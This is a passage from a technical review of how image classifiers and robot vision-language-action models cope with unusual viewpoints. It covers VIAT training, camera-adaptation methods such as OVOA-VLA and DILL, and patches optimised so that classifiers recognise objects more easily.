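| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, hardest views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, hardest views |
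|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| With renderings from usual viewpoints | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| With renderings from random viewpoints | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| VIAT | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

The gains are large, and accuracy on ordinary photographs barely falls. Random viewpoints alone account for about half the gain in the ResNet and 70 per cent of it in the vision transformer, and the search accounts for the rest.

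VIAT's gains extend to new objects, unlike those from Alcorn and colleagues' earlier training on strange poses. But VIAT's training included nine objects from every test class, each shown from many sides, and other experiments suggest that varied views of some classes do little to make models robust to new views of other classes.

The VIAT-trained transformer also scored 75.5 per cent on ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of about 100,000 difficult views that Ruan and colleagues made with the same search. The best of 40 other models scored 29.4 per cent. The benchmark contains 1,000 synthetic objects from the same 100 classes, and these are apparently the objects in the training collection. If so, the transformer had already trained on nine-tenths of them, and the comparison largely measures performance on familiar objects.

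On images from other sources, the gains shrink. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy.

| Test set | Photographs only | With random renderings | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V (rendered difficult views) | 28.2 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| MIRO (120 objects seen from many sides) | 57.4 | 58.8 | 65.9 |
| CO3D (video frames of everyday objects) | 64.7 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| ObjectNet | 35.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
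| ImageNet-R | 45.1 | 45.1 | 46.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0 | 18.7 | 20.3 |

VIAT raised accuracy by 51 points on views found by its own search, but by 11 points on an older set of rendered views and 1.5 on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet gain is no larger than the gain on ImageNet-R, where the main change is artistic style, so it may have little to do with viewpoint. On videos of five kinds of real object, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras.

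Ordinary photographs contain few of the worst viewpoints, which limits how much this training could help with such photographs. The renderings also differ from photographs in other ways. The method doesn't cover views from below, such as a chair seen from underneath, because the images used to build each NeRF came only from the upper hemisphere.

In the extended version of their work, Ruan and colleagues use randomised smoothing, as Wong and Kolter did for lighting, to guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same within some range of viewpoints. The guarantee applies to rendered images of an object that has a NeRF.

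### Moving a robot's camera

A new viewpoint causes a further problem for a robot. The correct arm movement, like a classifier's correct answer, stays the same when the camera moves, but it looks different in the picture. If the robot faces the camera, an arm movement to its left appears as a movement to the picture's right.

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the red block on the blue one", and output movements of a robot arm. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations. LIBERO is a commonly used benchmark of 40 simulated household tasks. LIBERO-Plus repeats them with changes to the camera, light, background, image noise and other conditions.

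In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a strong robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, without any adaptation. It completed 96.2 per cent of tasks under new lighting, 96.0 per cent with new textures and 93.5 per cent with image noise, but only 48.5 per cent from new camera positions.

Three recent methods improved on such results. Their tests differ, so the rows below show each method's gain over its own baseline and cannot be used to rank the methods.

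| Method | Test with moved cameras | Baseline | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LIBERO, new camera positions | 48.5 | 90.8 | One demonstration per task in the new setting |
| OVOA-VLA | LIBERO-Plus | 66.2 | 78.4 | Known camera positions in training |
| OVOA-VLA | Real robot, three tasks | 26.7 | 60.0 | The same |
| DILL | LIBERO-Plus, no wrist camera | 39.3 | 68.4 | Simulated training scenes with movable cameras |

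#### Adapting from one demonstration

Li and colleagues suspected that a moved camera upsets the part of the model that processes images, while the part that plans movements still works. To test this, they froze the whole model and learned only two lists of numbers, which scale and shift each image feature:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma) \odot F + \beta.$$

Here $F$ holds the image features, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ together have about 4,000 entries. This adjustment raised success from 48.5 to 87.1 per cent. Adapting the layers of the image-processing part, which added 4.7 million parameters, gave 90.8 per cent.

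The result supports their diagnosis, since such a small correction is very unlikely to have taught the model new movements. But a standard method that adapts the whole model from the same demonstrations reached 90.3 per cent, so the smaller corrections mainly improve efficiency. All of these methods receive a demonstration from the new setting, which makes the viewpoint foreseen. A user who moves the camera again would presumably need new demonstrations.

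Some models in the same comparison did not have this help. Two versions of GeoAware-VLA, whose image network encodes three-dimensional geometry, reached success rates of 77.9 and 82.6 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT, another robot model, reached 50.3 per cent, and 65.2 per cent after training on many camera positions. That model's success rate fell from 88.1 per cent for small camera changes to 42.1 per cent for large ones.

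#### Predicting movements as each camera sees them

OVOA-VLA, the method that Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *One View, One Action*, describe, gives the model more ways to connect pictures with movements. The usual training target is the arm's movement $\Delta p^{b}$ in the robot's own coordinates. Liu and colleagues also compute how the same movement looks from each camera $c$:

$$\Delta p^{c} = R\,\Delta p^{b},$$

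where the matrix $R$ rotates the robot's coordinates into the camera's. If the camera faces the robot, a movement of 10 centimetres to the robot's left becomes 10 centimetres to the camera's right. Separate parts of the model learn to predict the movement for each camera, and training links them to the part that controls the robot. One demonstration thus supplies several training targets at no extra cost in labels, as long as someone has measured the cameras' positions.

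On LIBERO-Plus, success with moved cameras rose from 66.2 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$ to 78.4 per cent when only the controlling part ran after training. Success was lower, at 75.4 per cent, when the camera-specific parts ran too, probably because their predictions became unreliable once the camera had moved. Running them did help when the arm started in an unusual position, raising success from 81.2 to 88.4 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$.

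Liu and colleagues tested each model on a real robot with a fixed camera in two new positions, running three tasks five times from each position. OVOA-VLA succeeded in 18 of 30 runs and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 8. If the runs were independent, the 33-point difference is uncertain by about 24 points either way, so OVOA-VLA is probably better, but it is unclear by how much.

The robot also had a wrist camera, which stayed in the same place on the wrist. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of the gripper doesn't depend on where the other camera is. This can make a large difference. On LIBERO-Plus's tests with moved cameras, OpenVLA-OFT scores 56.4 per cent in Liu and colleagues' comparison and 10.4 per cent in another that leaves out wrist cameras.

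#### Separating the task from its appearance

That other comparison comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Robot models tend to infer the task from how the scene looks, and Kim and colleagues developed a method called DILL to address this. In one test, the training data showed one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right, and they then swapped the viewpoints. An ordinary model never completed the task it was given, and usually did a task from the group it had seen from that side instead.

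DILL trains two encoders on clips of robot demonstrations. One learns to describe the task by giving similar numbers to the same clip under two different appearances, such as two viewpoints. The other learns to describe appearance by giving similar numbers to different clips with the same appearance. The robot model then learns to predict the task numbers a few moments ahead, while keeping its description of the present scene separate from the appearance numbers. It completed 58 per cent of the tasks in the swapped test.

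On LIBERO-Plus with no wrist camera, DILL succeeded in 68.4 per cent of runs with moved cameras. The same basic model trained on the same altered images without the two encoders succeeded in 39.3 per cent, so the gain did not come from the images alone. But DILL did worse than OpenVLA-OFT on the unaltered tasks (81.6 per cent against 95.3), under new backgrounds (70.0 against 93.6) and under new lighting (69.4 against 76.8). Kim and colleagues suggest that forcing a model to ignore appearance can remove information it needs.

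DILL's encoders were trained on changes of viewpoint, among others, so these camera tests measure a foreseen kind of variation on new tasks. Kim and colleagues also tested cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter in front of the camera, which they had left out of the training. On a real robot, DILL succeeded in 82.0 per cent of runs with these changes, against 64.0 per cent for the ordinary model. This is rare evidence that such training also helps with variations it did not include. It covers only visual changes, and Kim and colleagues note that biases in object layout or in the wording of instructions would need other training data.

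### Designing objects that are easy to recognise

In some settings, people control the object as well as the model. For example, a delivery drone's operator can repaint the landing pad. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) use this freedom to make objects easier for an existing classifier to recognise.

Salman and colleagues reverse the aim of an adversarial attack and look for the alteration that lowers the classifier's loss most:

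$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

They optimise either a printed patch or the surface texture of a three-dimensional model. For a patch, the program pastes the current design onto training images of one class at random positions, sizes and angles, computes how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and changes the pixels to reduce the loss. It does not change the classifier.

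A patch covering 5 per cent of the picture raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs by 26.3 points. It raised accuracy on the simulated corruptions of ImageNet-C by an average of 31.7 points, although neither the classifier nor the patch had been trained on any of them. In a flight simulator, a drone landed more reliably in bad weather on a pad with an optimised texture.

Salman and colleagues also printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed the objects with a phone from many angles.

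| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22 | 83 |
| Eggnog container | 22 | 44 |
| Coffee pot | 39 | 56 |
| Toy plane | 67 | 83 |

Every percentage matches a multiple of one eighteenth, which suggests about 18 poses per object. The improvement is clear for the car and less certain for the other objects. Even so, a patch optimised only on flat images helped with real changes of pose, light and camera that its designers had not modelled.

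The patch can do this because it adds a strong signal for the correct class to the picture, much as a barcode would. The classifier does not get better at recognising the object underneath, and would probably classify other things with the same patch as racing cars. The method therefore suits landing pads and factory parts, whose owners can mark them correctly, but does not help with objects that the designer does not control.
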